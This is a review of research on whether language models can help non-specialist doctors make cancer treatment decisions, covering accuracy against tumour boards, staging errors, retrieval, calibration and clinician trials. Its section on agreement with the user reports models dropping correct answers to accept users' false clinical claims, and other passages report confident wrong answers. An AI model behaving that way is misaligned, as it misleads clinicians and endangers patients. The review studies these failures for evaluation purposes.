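The agreement rate also depends on how varied the decisions are. In the Italian study of early breast cancer, 86.1% of patients had surgery first. A program that always recommended surgery first would agree with those doctors 86% of the time but be wrong for every woman who needed drugs first, including the physician's patient. In the melanoma study, the board chose surgery alone for 102 of the 151 patients, so a program that always gave that answer would have matched the board 68% of the time.

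Real models have made mistakes of this kind. Asoglu and colleagues cite a pancreatic cancer study by Mergen and colleagues in which a model was 78.6% accurate overall but identified none of the patients who should have had chemotherapy before surgery. In Aachen, GPT-5.4 agreed with the board on only two of the six bile duct patients for whom the board wanted drugs first. It mostly proposed palliative drugs for such patients, as if their cancer were incurable.

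Concordance also reflects local practice. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* and found concordance ranging from 23.2% to 99%. The 99% came from a decision-tree program for prostate cancer that follows the branches of a guideline. The language models in the review were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about current ones. The largest group of studies were of IBM's older system, Watson for Oncology, whose concordance tended to be lower where patients had limited access to the drugs it recommended. Umihanic and colleagues describe a Chinese study in which Watson agreed with doctors on only 27.5% of chemotherapy decisions for metastatic breast cancer, partly because it recommended drugs that China did not have. Low concordance can therefore reflect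 unavailable drugs as well as poor clinical recommendations, and a hospital would fix these problems in different ways.

Reviewers can rate a model's plans highly even when those plans differ from the doctors'. In Inner Mongolia, reviewers preferred the models' plans, although only 23 to 24% of them were at least 60% similar to the doctors' plans. Li and colleagues write that models and clinicians agreed closely in early disease, but their table contradicts this, since at most three of each model's 24 stage I plans reached 60% similarity.

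Measured accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which every GPT-3.5 answer contained at least one treatment that the guideline supported, but 34.3% also contained at least one that it did not. A researcher could report this as complete success or as failure in about a third of cases. An oncologist could rule out the unsupported treatment, but a non-specialist might not recognize it.

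### Results from general medicine

Researchers have a firmer standard for judging diagnosis, because a finished case usually has a known answer. In April 2026, *Science* published a study by Brodeur and colleagues that tested a language model on doctors' reasoning tasks. The software vendor OnPage reported the result in an article titled *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, and argued that a general practitioner with such a model could take patients further before turning to a specialist. This result is more relevant to first suspecting cancer than to choosing treatment. It makes it plausible that a model could match a generalist at that first step, although doing well on reasoning tasks is not the same as picking out the one dangerous lump in a family practice.

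### Weak points by stage and task

Models tend to do worse when the disease is advanced. In Adana, GPT-5 scored about 92% of the maximum in early-stage disease and 87% in advanced disease. Its lowest scores, just under 86%, were in cases where newer drugs were relevant. These differences in score are small. The pattern in advanced liver cancer was more striking.

*Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 on 13,614 patients from a Korean registry, diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. The models chose a treatment for each patient, and their choice matched the treatment doctors had given in only 27 to 33% of cases.

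In early-stage disease, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation had a 26% lower risk of death after statistical adjustment (hazard ratio 0.74). In advanced disease, patients whose treatment matched a model's recommendation had a higher risk of death, by 48% to 65% across all three models.

This does not show that the models' advice would have killed people, and no patient was treated because of it. In advanced disease, doctors often treated the tumour directly when the patient's liver still worked well, whereas the guidelines recommended drugs that act on the whole body. Patients with healthier livers tend to live longer whatever their treatment, and statistical adjustment may not have removed that advantage. The registry also lacked details such as the tumour's position in the liver, which can determine whether a surgeon can remove it. The models were 2024 versions, and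 the researchers gave them patients as spreadsheet rows, which is not how a clinician would ask. Still, doctors were apparently using information about liver function that the models gave less weight.

The most detailed evidence on where models fail comes from *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. They divided each patient's care into six phases: ordering tests, diagnosis, staging, treatment, side effects and follow-up. At each point, the model saw only what the doctors could have known by then. The researchers wrote 17,688 marking criteria tailored to individual patients, such as whether the answer asked for a test the patient needed.

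An answer earned 1 point for each criterion it met, half a point for each it partly met and nothing for each it omitted. It lost half a point for each criterion it got wrong. An answer that met two of four criteria, omitted one and got one wrong would therefore score (1 + 1 + 0 − 0.5) ÷ 4, or 37.5 out of 100.

The models' decisions scored between 57 and 95 in diagnosis but only between 9 and 56 in staging. GPT-5.1, the best model overall, scored 94.7 in diagnosis, 94.3 in treatment and 54.2 in staging. The penalty for wrong answers only partly explains the low staging scores. Across all the models, answers were wrong on 48.2% of the criteria for staging decisions and did not address another 3.1%, so they met fewer than half even in part. Models misread how far the tumour had invaded, counted harmless lymph nodes as cancerous or applied the wrong rule for combining the findings.

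The good treatment scores probably reflect, in part, earlier work by specialists, because the record normally contains the hospital's own staging by the time treatment starts. A clinician with no specialist to stage the cancer would have to start by asking the model to do it, and staging is the step the model does worst. Staging may be easier for breast cancer, since a tumour's size in centimetres needs less interpretation than a description of invasion near the skull base, but the study covered only one cancer.

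In most other phases, the models' errors were mainly omissions. When ordering tests, they omitted 33.4% of what the decision criteria required and got only 0.3% wrong. In follow-up, they omitted 30.4% and got 1.0% wrong. Typical omissions were hepatitis B screening and hearing and dental checks before treatment, which a non-specialist could easily overlook. The best models omitted far less, and GPT-5.1 missed only 1.9% of the required decisions about tests.

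The wording of the question also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues asked each question in three ways while keeping the patient and the marking criteria the same. A broad request to assess the patient and decide the next step lowered the quality of decisions for all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points compared with a question about the specific task. A detailed checklist raised it for 28 models, by a median of 2.2 points, but most models then made more claims that the record did not support. Non-specialists are more likely to ask the broad question because they lack the knowledge to write the checklist. A hospital could write the checklists for them, but this would probably lead to more unsupported claims.

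Another language model marked the test. It agreed with clinical experts on 80% of the criteria in a sample, and the experts agreed with one another on 84%, so its marks are reasonably trustworthy. GPT-5.1's score of 94 for treatment is impressive, but it cannot establish specialist-level accuracy because no doctors took the test, so we don't know what a specialist would have scored.

### What retrieval adds

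Some of these failures come from missing or outdated knowledge. Retrieval, which lets a model look up sources, should reduce them. *Guideline-anchored retrieval-augmented generation outperforms baseline and literature-only configurations in gynecologic oncology* (Dukes, Yost and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with and without access to the NCCN guidelines on 50 gynaecological cancer cases. Three specialists scored the answers from −1 to +1 for agreement with guidelines, with a penalty for invented content. GPT-5 averaged 0.65 alone and 0.83 with the guidelines. OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that searched the medical literature but did not yet have those guidelines, averaged 0.70.

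The specialists were marking agreement with guidelines, so the test favours a system that has the guideline. That is not a problem for a clinician who wants to know what the guideline recommends. The specialists agreed only modestly with each other on the scores, and least on the penalty for invented content. *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* cites an earlier, similar study by Ferber and colleagues, in which GPT-4's concordance was 84% with added context and 57% without it.

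A later study by the same group reported a much larger gain, which is easy to misread. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) listed 109 statements that complete answers to 20 invented cases should contain. GPT-4 alone supplied 30.3% of them, while an agent, a system in which GPT-4 chooses and runs other software, supplied 87.2%.

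The agent could search about 6,800 medical documents, measure tumours on scans, predict mutations from microscope slides and query a database of cancer mutations. GPT-4 alone had none of these tools, and in some cases it replied that it could not solve the problem. Much of the gain therefore came from access to the patient's results. A clinician who already has the radiologist's and pathologist's reports and types them in can expect a smaller improvement.

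Retrieval is well suited to recommending drugs that target particular mutations, because regulators often approve new ones. In *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) connected a model to the Molecular Oncology Almanac, a Dana-Farber Cancer Institute database that links changes in a tumour's genes to treatments. The system reached up to 95% accuracy on invented queries and 93% on queries from practising oncologists. Unlike an oncologist, however, a family doctor may not know which mutation to ask about, or even that the tumour needs testing.

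Other systems retrieve past decisions as well as guidelines. ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) describes HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers that uses guideline flowcharts, published research and more than 2,000 earlier tumour board discussions. It agreed with the board in 81.8% of 555 cases at a second hospital. In a one-month silent trial, where it ran on live cases but treating clinicians could not see its output, it agreed in 82.8% of 64 cases. A system that looks up past board decisions will tend to repeat the boards' habits, so retrieval may raise agreement more than it raises accuracy. The result from the second hospital is some reassurance that HemaGuide was not just repeating one board's preferences.

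Models can still give wrong answers when they have the right guidelines. Babic and colleagues gave all four models the melanoma guidelines for the year of each patient's diagnosis, and raters still disagreed with two of the models about a fifth of the time. Yang and colleagues also supplied guidelines, and their models matched the doctors in at most a third of cases. Retrieval is also unlikely to correct a staging mistake, because a model that misjudges how far a cancer has spread will look up the treatment for the wrong stage.

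References do not make an answer easy to check either. Experts examined the 257 references in the answers from Ferber and colleagues' agent and found that 194 supported the accompanying statement, 59 did not match it, and four were wrong. They also judged six of the 245 passages in the agent's answers harmful. A physician who checked the references before acting would find that about one in four did not support the advice, and would then have to decide whether the advice was wrong or only the reference.

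## Why do models give confident wrong answers, and can these be detected?

A confident wrong answer shows no sign of doubt that would prompt a check. If a model expressed doubt when advising the physician to operate first on her HER2-positive patient, she would probably call someone, but if it gave the same advice in a fluent paragraph with a reference, she might send the patient straight to surgery. Such answers result partly from how developers train and test models and partly from how clinicians ask questions. Researchers can detect some of them in advance, including in oncology, but still miss many.

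### Guessing and old knowledge

Language models learn from text in which questions are usually followed by answers and rarely by "I don't know". In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is one reason models answer when they should decline. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Scoring can also encourage models to guess. Many tests of medical knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, so a developer who selects models by these scores will favour those that guess.

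A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing worse than giving no answer. In the nasopharyngeal cancer study described earlier, a wrong statement lost half a point and an omission lost nothing. A statement with probability p of being right therefore earned p − ½(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above one-third. If a wrong statement lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only if p were above 90%.

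Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether models would decline to answer by taking 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option in 19% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 38%. The test is somewhat unfair, because many of the questions contained enough information, and a model that had worked out the missing answer may have picked the nearest one on the list. Still, GPT-5 chose a wrong medical answer four times out of five when it could have declined. Models may decline even less without such an option, since *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that offering one helped more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt.

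Outdated knowledge can produce equally confident errors. Surgery used to be the normal first treatment for patients like the physician's, so older medical texts are likely to recommend it. A model can repeat that advice as fluently as current advice.

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (De Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 72 real breast cancer cases. Although some of the systems could use outside tools or check their own facts, oncologists who examined the errors still found outdated claims, wrong citations and overconfidence. The gynaecological cancer study showed that retrieval reduces such errors, but a clinician cannot assume that it has removed them.

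### A false premise in the question

Suppose the physician writes that the surgeon will remove the tumour next week and asks only which tests the patient needs before the anaesthetic. A model could correctly list the blood tests and heart checks, and the patient would still miss the drugs she should have had before surgery. A good reply would add that a patient with a 3 cm HER2-positive tumour should see a medical oncologist before the operation.

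*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on similar questions written from the patient's point of view. In one, a person whose bladder cancer has grown into the muscle has heard that it requires immediate surgery and asks how to speed up recovery. The model should point out that some patients can have a combination of other treatments instead. To build the test, the researchers collected 994 myths about cancer, had language models write questions based on them, and kept the questions where a model failed to correct the myth. Cancer physicians checked these and approved 585.

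In the first version of *Cancer-Myth*, no model fully corrected more than 30% of the false premises in the study's questions. In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet still corrected no more than 43%. The researchers selected questions that earlier models had failed, so the failure rate on ordinary questions is probably much lower.

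GPT-4-Turbo corrected only 15% of the false premises, even though its general answers were good. Physicians rated its replies to 25 real patient questions at 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for replies by medical social workers.

Clinicians' questions may be more likely than patients' to mislead a model. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models accepted invented clinical details and reasoned from them in 50 to 82% of cases. Models were most easily misled when the false detail appeared in authoritative clinical prose, which is how doctors write. The article, which has several authors from the company Atman Labs, argues against AI triage without a clinician, but a clinician's mistaken note could mislead a model in the same way.

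### Agreement with the user

A model may also give the right answer and then abandon it. Suppose it correctly advises drugs before surgery, the physician replies that her surgeon always operates first in these cases, and the model then agrees with the surgeon. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) defines medical sycophancy as a shift towards the user's false claim at the expense of the verified answer. By this definition, it can occur in the model's first reply, if the question already contains the claim, or later, when the user challenges a correct answer.

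Training models to be warmer may contribute to confident wrong answers. Sivanathan and colleagues cite evidence that it can make a model more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations under five levels of pressure to accept false claims about patients' records. At the highest level, the user attributed the claim to a doctor named in the record and told the model to withdraw its disagreement. Smaller models generally accepted the claims more often as the pressure rose, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, two of the strongest tested, accepted them only occasionally. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy therefore has more reason to worry about the model accepting users' false claims than one using the strongest models.

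### Missing facts

The physician could also leave out the HER2 result. She might write only that her patient has a 3 cm breast cancer and an enlarged node, and ask whether to use the surgeon's free slot. The question then has no single right answer, because whether surgery should come first depends on the tumour's receptors.

A model that recommended surgery anyway would often match usual practice, since most breast cancers are not HER2-positive and most patients have surgery first. But for this patient the advice would be wrong, and the reply would not show that it was based on a guess about her receptor status. The model should ask for the biopsy result before advising on surgery.

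Models often fail to detect missing information. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the models had the complete history, they indicated in 5.2% of cases that they could not yet decide. With a fifth of the information, that share rose to only 13.8%.

*Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (Seah, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in seven models' lists of radiotherapy side effects. The lists were for 21 invented breast cancer patients, 18 of them adapted from the AMIE cases, and they changed substantially when the researchers added the part of the chest treated or the type of radiotherapy. The prompt told the models to return only a list, so they could not ask for this detail, but a clinician reading a list made without it would not know how much it mattered. The lists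 also tended to omit rare and long-term effects, which a family doctor may be the first to see years later.

### The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark

The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, published in August 2026, tests whether models notice missing facts and choose the right part of a guideline. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. Of its 2,005 items, 1,586 come from 69 NCCN guidelines and 419 from published case reports of colorectal cancer. A language model helped turn the guidelines into questions of six types.

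| Question type | What the model must do | Items | Items no model got right | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel options | Distinguish between treatments that the guideline allows | 920 | 21.7% | 49.7% |
| Missing information | Ask for the fact on which the decision depends | 348 | 47.4% | 24.1% |
| Handoff within a guideline | Move the patient to another section | 136 | 77.2% | 14.0% |
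| Upstream routing | Choose the right pathway before choosing a treatment | 110 | 64.5% | 19.1% |
| Evidence resolution | Name the evidence that would settle which pathway applies | 69 | 34.8% | 44.8% |
| Single path | Follow the only pathway the guideline supports | 3 | 66.7% | not given |

The physician's question resembles a routing decision. Someone has to recognise that her patient belongs on the drugs-first pathway before anyone chooses a drug or an operation.

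Nine models were tested in May 2026, four closed commercial models and five with openly available weights. Each returned its decision, next step and reasoning in a fixed format. A program containing no language model marked the answers, so the same answer always received the same mark.

The program first checked whether the model had made the right kind of decision, such as stopping to ask for information or going ahead. It then compared the content with the reference answer. It matched requested facts using a dictionary of synonyms. For next steps, it checked whether the two answers shared enough words, and for the colorectal cases it compared lists of drugs. It marked each answer correct, partial or incorrect.

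Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the guideline items, with 37.2% correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worst, with 15.8%. On 845 of the 2,005 items (42.1%), none of the nine models gave a correct answer. All nine were correct on only 78. Combining the models would therefore have limited value, because even choosing a correct answer every time at least one model gave one would get only 57.9% of items right.

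GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were much more decisive than the other seven models, making unsafe commitments on 20.6% and 20.9% of guideline items, compared with 4.2 to 7.7% for the others. An unsafe commitment meant acting when the reference answer required more information, or selecting a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. This decisiveness did not bring higher scores, as the two models ranked sixth and ninth on these items.

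Newer versions were not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to request evidence 155 times, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did so four times and scored lower. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the change to tuning for decisiveness, but they measured only the models' behavior, not how developers trained them.

The models also made the opposite mistake on 3.1 to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. Their reasoning contained the right next step, but they did not choose it in their final answer. Often they listed the right treatment and then asked for more information, or offered several treatments without choosing one. A specialist reading the reasoning might recognise the right option, but a non-specialist would have little basis for choosing it over the others.

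### How much of the 42% is model failure?

The headline figure of 42.1% unsolved items combines two very different tasks. For the colorectal cases, the reference answer was the treatment the patient's doctors had given. Journals mostly publish case reports that are unusual in some way, so a model that recommended standard treatment could be marked wrong. In 66.4% of the colorectal cases, no model matched the doctors. Excluding these cases lowers the share of unsolved items to 35.7%.

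The lower figure counts a third of the guideline items as unsolved, but all nine models gave incorrect answers on only nine of them. On the other unsolved guideline items, at least one answer earned partial credit. Across the whole benchmark, all nine answers were partial on 481 of the 845 unsolved items. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the program's cutoff between partial and correct answers.

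Zhang, Li and colleagues reply that the partial answers were poor, averaging 0.09 out of 1 for content. But the same matching program produced that score, and it can reject a valid answer worded differently from the reference. In the colorectal cases, its strictest comparison counted capecitabine as a mismatch for fluorouracil, although the drugs are closely related and doctors can often use either.

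Two oncologists checked the program's marks on a sample of 225 items. One agreed with 97.3% of the partial marks and the other with 91.0%. Even a few marking errors matter, because an unsolved item becomes solved if just one of its nine answers should have been marked correct. If 2.7% of partial marks were too low and the errors were independent, about 22% of items with nine partial answers would contain a correct one. If 9% were too low, the share would be about 57%. The true shares are probably smaller, because the models often gave similar answers, so marking errors would tend to cluster on the same items.

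Faulty reference answers are a smaller problem for the guideline items. Two other oncologists audited the reference answers for 80 of the unsolved items. They agreed that two were wrong, and one of them judged a third answer wrong. However, only three of the 80 items came from the colorectal cases, which make up a third of the unsolved items, so the audit is weak evidence about the colorectal answers.

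The scoring also favoured caution. Zhang, Li and colleagues first describe the parallel-option items as requiring a choice of treatment, but later count them among the 84% of guideline items on which the model should ask for more information. If the second description is right, choosing a treatment on these items would count as an unsafe commitment, which could explain part of the gap between the two decisive models and the rest.

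The seven cautious models went ahead or rerouted the patient on only 5 to 9% of items, although about 16% of the guideline items called for one of these. Some of their poor results on routing may therefore reflect a habit of asking for more rather than an inability to find the right pathway.

No oncologists took the test, so nobody knows how many of the unsolved items a specialist would have answered correctly under the same marking. The benchmark gives good evidence that models differ in how readily they commit to an answer, but weaker evidence that they cannot make 42% of oncology decisions. Developers have also released stronger models since.

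### Calibration

If models cannot avoid wrong answers, they could at least report lower confidence in them. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated model reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time.

Researchers usually summarise this as the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, such as 80 to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

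Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all bands. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The first band is off by 10 percentage points and the second by none, so the error is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

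Tahermazandarani and colleagues measured highly confident errors on their 500 medical questions before removing any answers. They counted an error as highly confident if the model reported more than 80% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Highly confident errors, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.04 | 3.4% |
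| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.12 | 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.49 | 49.8% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4o was highly confident in about five out of six of its errors and GPT-5 in about one in five. A clinician who could see GPT-5's confidence figure would therefore have had a warning for most of its errors. Mistral-7B, a small model that a clinic could run on its own equipment, was highly confident in almost every error.

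These were exam questions with a fixed list of answers, and good calibration on them may not carry over to a difficult cancer case. When the researchers warned GPT-5 that the information might be insufficient, its average confidence fell by only about one percentage point. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average on general tasks, and more so when the task was hard. If the same is true in oncology, stated confidence will be least reliable for the patients who most need a specialist.

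A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence can be used to find its wrong answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every question has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check.

### Handing over uncertain cases

In a handover, the model gives no advice and the case goes to a human specialist. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. The hospital hands over the 200 questions where the model's confidence is lowest, which account for 60 of the errors. The model then has 40 errors in the remaining 800 answers, an error rate of 5%.

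If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 cases sent to specialists would be no different from a random sample. They would contain about 20 errors and the other 800 about 80, so the specialists' review would not lower the 10% error rate among the remaining answers.

Even in the successful version, specialists review 140 answers that were already right, and the 40 remaining errors are ones in which the model was relatively confident. A clinician who knows that the system refers doubtful cases to specialists may check those 40 less carefully.

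The best evidence that right answers can be sorted from wrong ones in oncology comes from lung cancer. In *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), 13 oncologists traced the records of 121 patients through the NCCN guideline to a recommended treatment. Several models, including GPT-5, then made repeated recommendations for each patient from the same records. A simple statistical classifier used each model's consistency across runs, and the agreement between models, to predict whether each recommendation was right.

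The researchers measured the classifier by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect sorting would score 1. The classifier averaged 0.804, but one weak model inflated that average. Llama 3.3 was right in only 11% of cases, which made its errors easy to predict, and the classifier scored 0.981 on it. Its lowest score was 0.703, on DeepSeek-R1. In the handover example, a system that only separated the 200 doubtful answers from the other 800 would score about 0.72, so sorting that well in oncology seems achievable.

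Handing cases to specialists can make a model safe only if the model is already fairly accurate, and these models were wrong far more often than in the example. The best of them matched the oncologists' treatment in only 36% of cases. Suppose a model is wrong on 640 of 1,000 such cases, and the hospital again hands over 60% of the wrong answers and about 16% of the right ones. The hospital would send 440 cases to specialists, and the model would still be wrong on 256 of the remaining 560, or 46%.

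The 36% probably understates the models' ability, because the recommended treatment had to match a single endpoint out of the many in the guideline. When two oncologists reviewed the same record, they chose the same treatment only 64% of the time, though only 11 records were reviewed this way.

Checking whether repeated answers agree can also miss errors, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from a small model. On a standard set of medical exam questions, 13.4% of its unanimous answers were wrong. If a model has learned the old rule that surgery comes first, asking it eight times about the physician's patient could produce eight identical wrong answers.

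Wang and colleagues tried to expose such errors by searching for evidence against the unanimous answer and asking the model again. In their tests, the model changed 14.0 to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5% of its right ones. They combined this check with a measure of whether the model's eight explanations supported one another. This let them answer a little over half of the unanimous exam questions with an error rate of 9.0%, a modest improvement on 13.4%. Their method also provides a statistical guarantee on the error rate, but only if the new questions resemble those used to set the threshold. The guarantee would not apply in a district hospital if the threshold had been set on exam questions or in a large cancer centre.

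A simpler approach is to let the model choose when to hand over, but current models differ in when they do so. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT complete or incomplete information about 50 invented patients, without telling the models how much was missing. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of 200 situations. When given all the available facts, Qwen still asked for more in half the cases, while Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92%.

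Yang and Wu also compared Qwen with a version that could only decide or decline. Adding the option to ask for a fact prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some right ones. The cases were from general medicine, not cancer, but a hospital choosing a model for handover would face the same trade-off. It would need to test the model on its own patients and work out how many cases its specialists could take.

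## Do non-specialists use good advice and catch bad advice?

How much a language model helps or harms care depends on whether clinicians take its good advice and reject its bad advice. In most randomised studies outside oncology, doctors with a language model wrote better plans than those without, but they left out much of its good advice, and some followed advice that was wrong. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with non-specialists and cancer cases, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

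### Potential for harm in the advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025, updated 2026). They began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the record. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details such as ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients.

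Eight language models then proposed sensible and foolish actions a doctor might take in each case. The researchers merged these into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out of a plan was an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less meant the doctor should not take it, so recommending it was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three raters judged it severe.

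The specialties were allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, haematology, infectious diseases, nephrology, neurology and pulmonology. Oncology was not included, although haematologists treat blood cancers and some patients in the other specialties have cancer. One allergy case is a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

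Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four commercial tools that use retrieval. The best system gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst did so in 24.6%. The four retrieval tools had the lowest rates, with no significant difference between them. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a non-specialist is least likely to notice.

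The researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The best model removed more than nine-tenths of this risk, but the worst removed only a third. The physician with the HER2-positive patient would do something even without a model, so her own unaided plan is a fairer comparison than doing nothing.

These percentages do not predict how many patients would come to harm. A language model marked the answers, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. But it often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. However, every model did worse when the researchers added details that should not have changed the advice, and real records contain many such details.

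### Generalists with and without a model

Wu and colleagues then tested 101 American generalists, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine, on the same 100 cases. Each doctor wrote plans for six of them. For two cases, the doctor could use the internet and reference works but no AI. For another two, the researchers supplied a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the remaining two, the doctor could use anything, including commercial AI tools. Plans scored higher for including the right actions and avoiding the wrong ones, and severe errors counted much more than mild ones.

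Doctors scored higher with access to AI, whether they had the supplied chat window or a free choice of tools. Since the researchers randomised the order, this is good evidence that access improved the written plans. The gain was modest, and doctors with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone.

One reason is that many doctors hardly used the model. Only 72 of the 101 doctors sent GPT-5.4 any messages, and they averaged 1.8 per case. Doctors who used AI scored well above those who did not, but this comparison is weaker than the randomised one because doctors who chose to use AI may have differed in skill from those who did not. Sending more messages was not associated with a better plan.

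The other reason is that doctors left many appropriate recommendations from their chats out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, including any bad advice, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4. In this study, the doctors therefore lost more by leaving out good advice than they gained by leaving out bad advice.

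### Why doctors leave advice out

Some of this filtering may have been sensible. The raters in NOHARM considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or the strain on services. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that physicians concentrate on the most useful next steps, spread tests over several visits and ration referrals, whereas a model can simply list every textbook test. A family doctor who drops five of a model's twelve suggestions may be exercising judgment, even though all five will be marked as omissions.

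In that study, nine primary care physicians were asked to revise their plans after reading a model's recommendations. In specialist cases, the share of evidence-based recommendations in their plans rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. They left their plans unchanged in 7.5% of those cases, compared with 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases, and few of their changes made a plan worse. Nine physicians are too few to give a reliable average, but it is encouraging that they relied on the model more in the cases they knew less about.

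Distrust is another possible reason. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies found this tendency, and it was strongest in highly trained experts. A family doctor advising on breast cancer is an expert in medicine but not in oncology, so it is unclear how much she would distrust the advice.

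### General cardiologists with AMIE

The closest test of a generalist helped by a specialist-level model comes from cardiology. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used AMIE, the system from the breast cancer study, running on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took the records of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient. One of them, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and ask AMIE questions in a chat window. A subspecialist in inherited heart disease then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which one had been made with AMIE's help.

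| Subspecialists' judgment | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (20.6% were ties) | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The differences in errors and missing content are unlikely to be due to chance. Significant errors appeared in 14 of the assisted assessments and 26 of the unassisted ones. The subspecialists preferred the assisted doctors' management plans and choice of further tests, but saw no clear difference in diagnosis or in triage, which here meant deciding whether the patient needed a specialist centre.

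Earlier trials of GPT-4 had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit for diagnosis. Doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial with 92 physicians, access to GPT-4 raised overall scores on patient management cases by about 6.5 points. The HER2 physician already has a diagnosis from the biopsy and is asking about management, so the second trial is somewhat encouraging for her.

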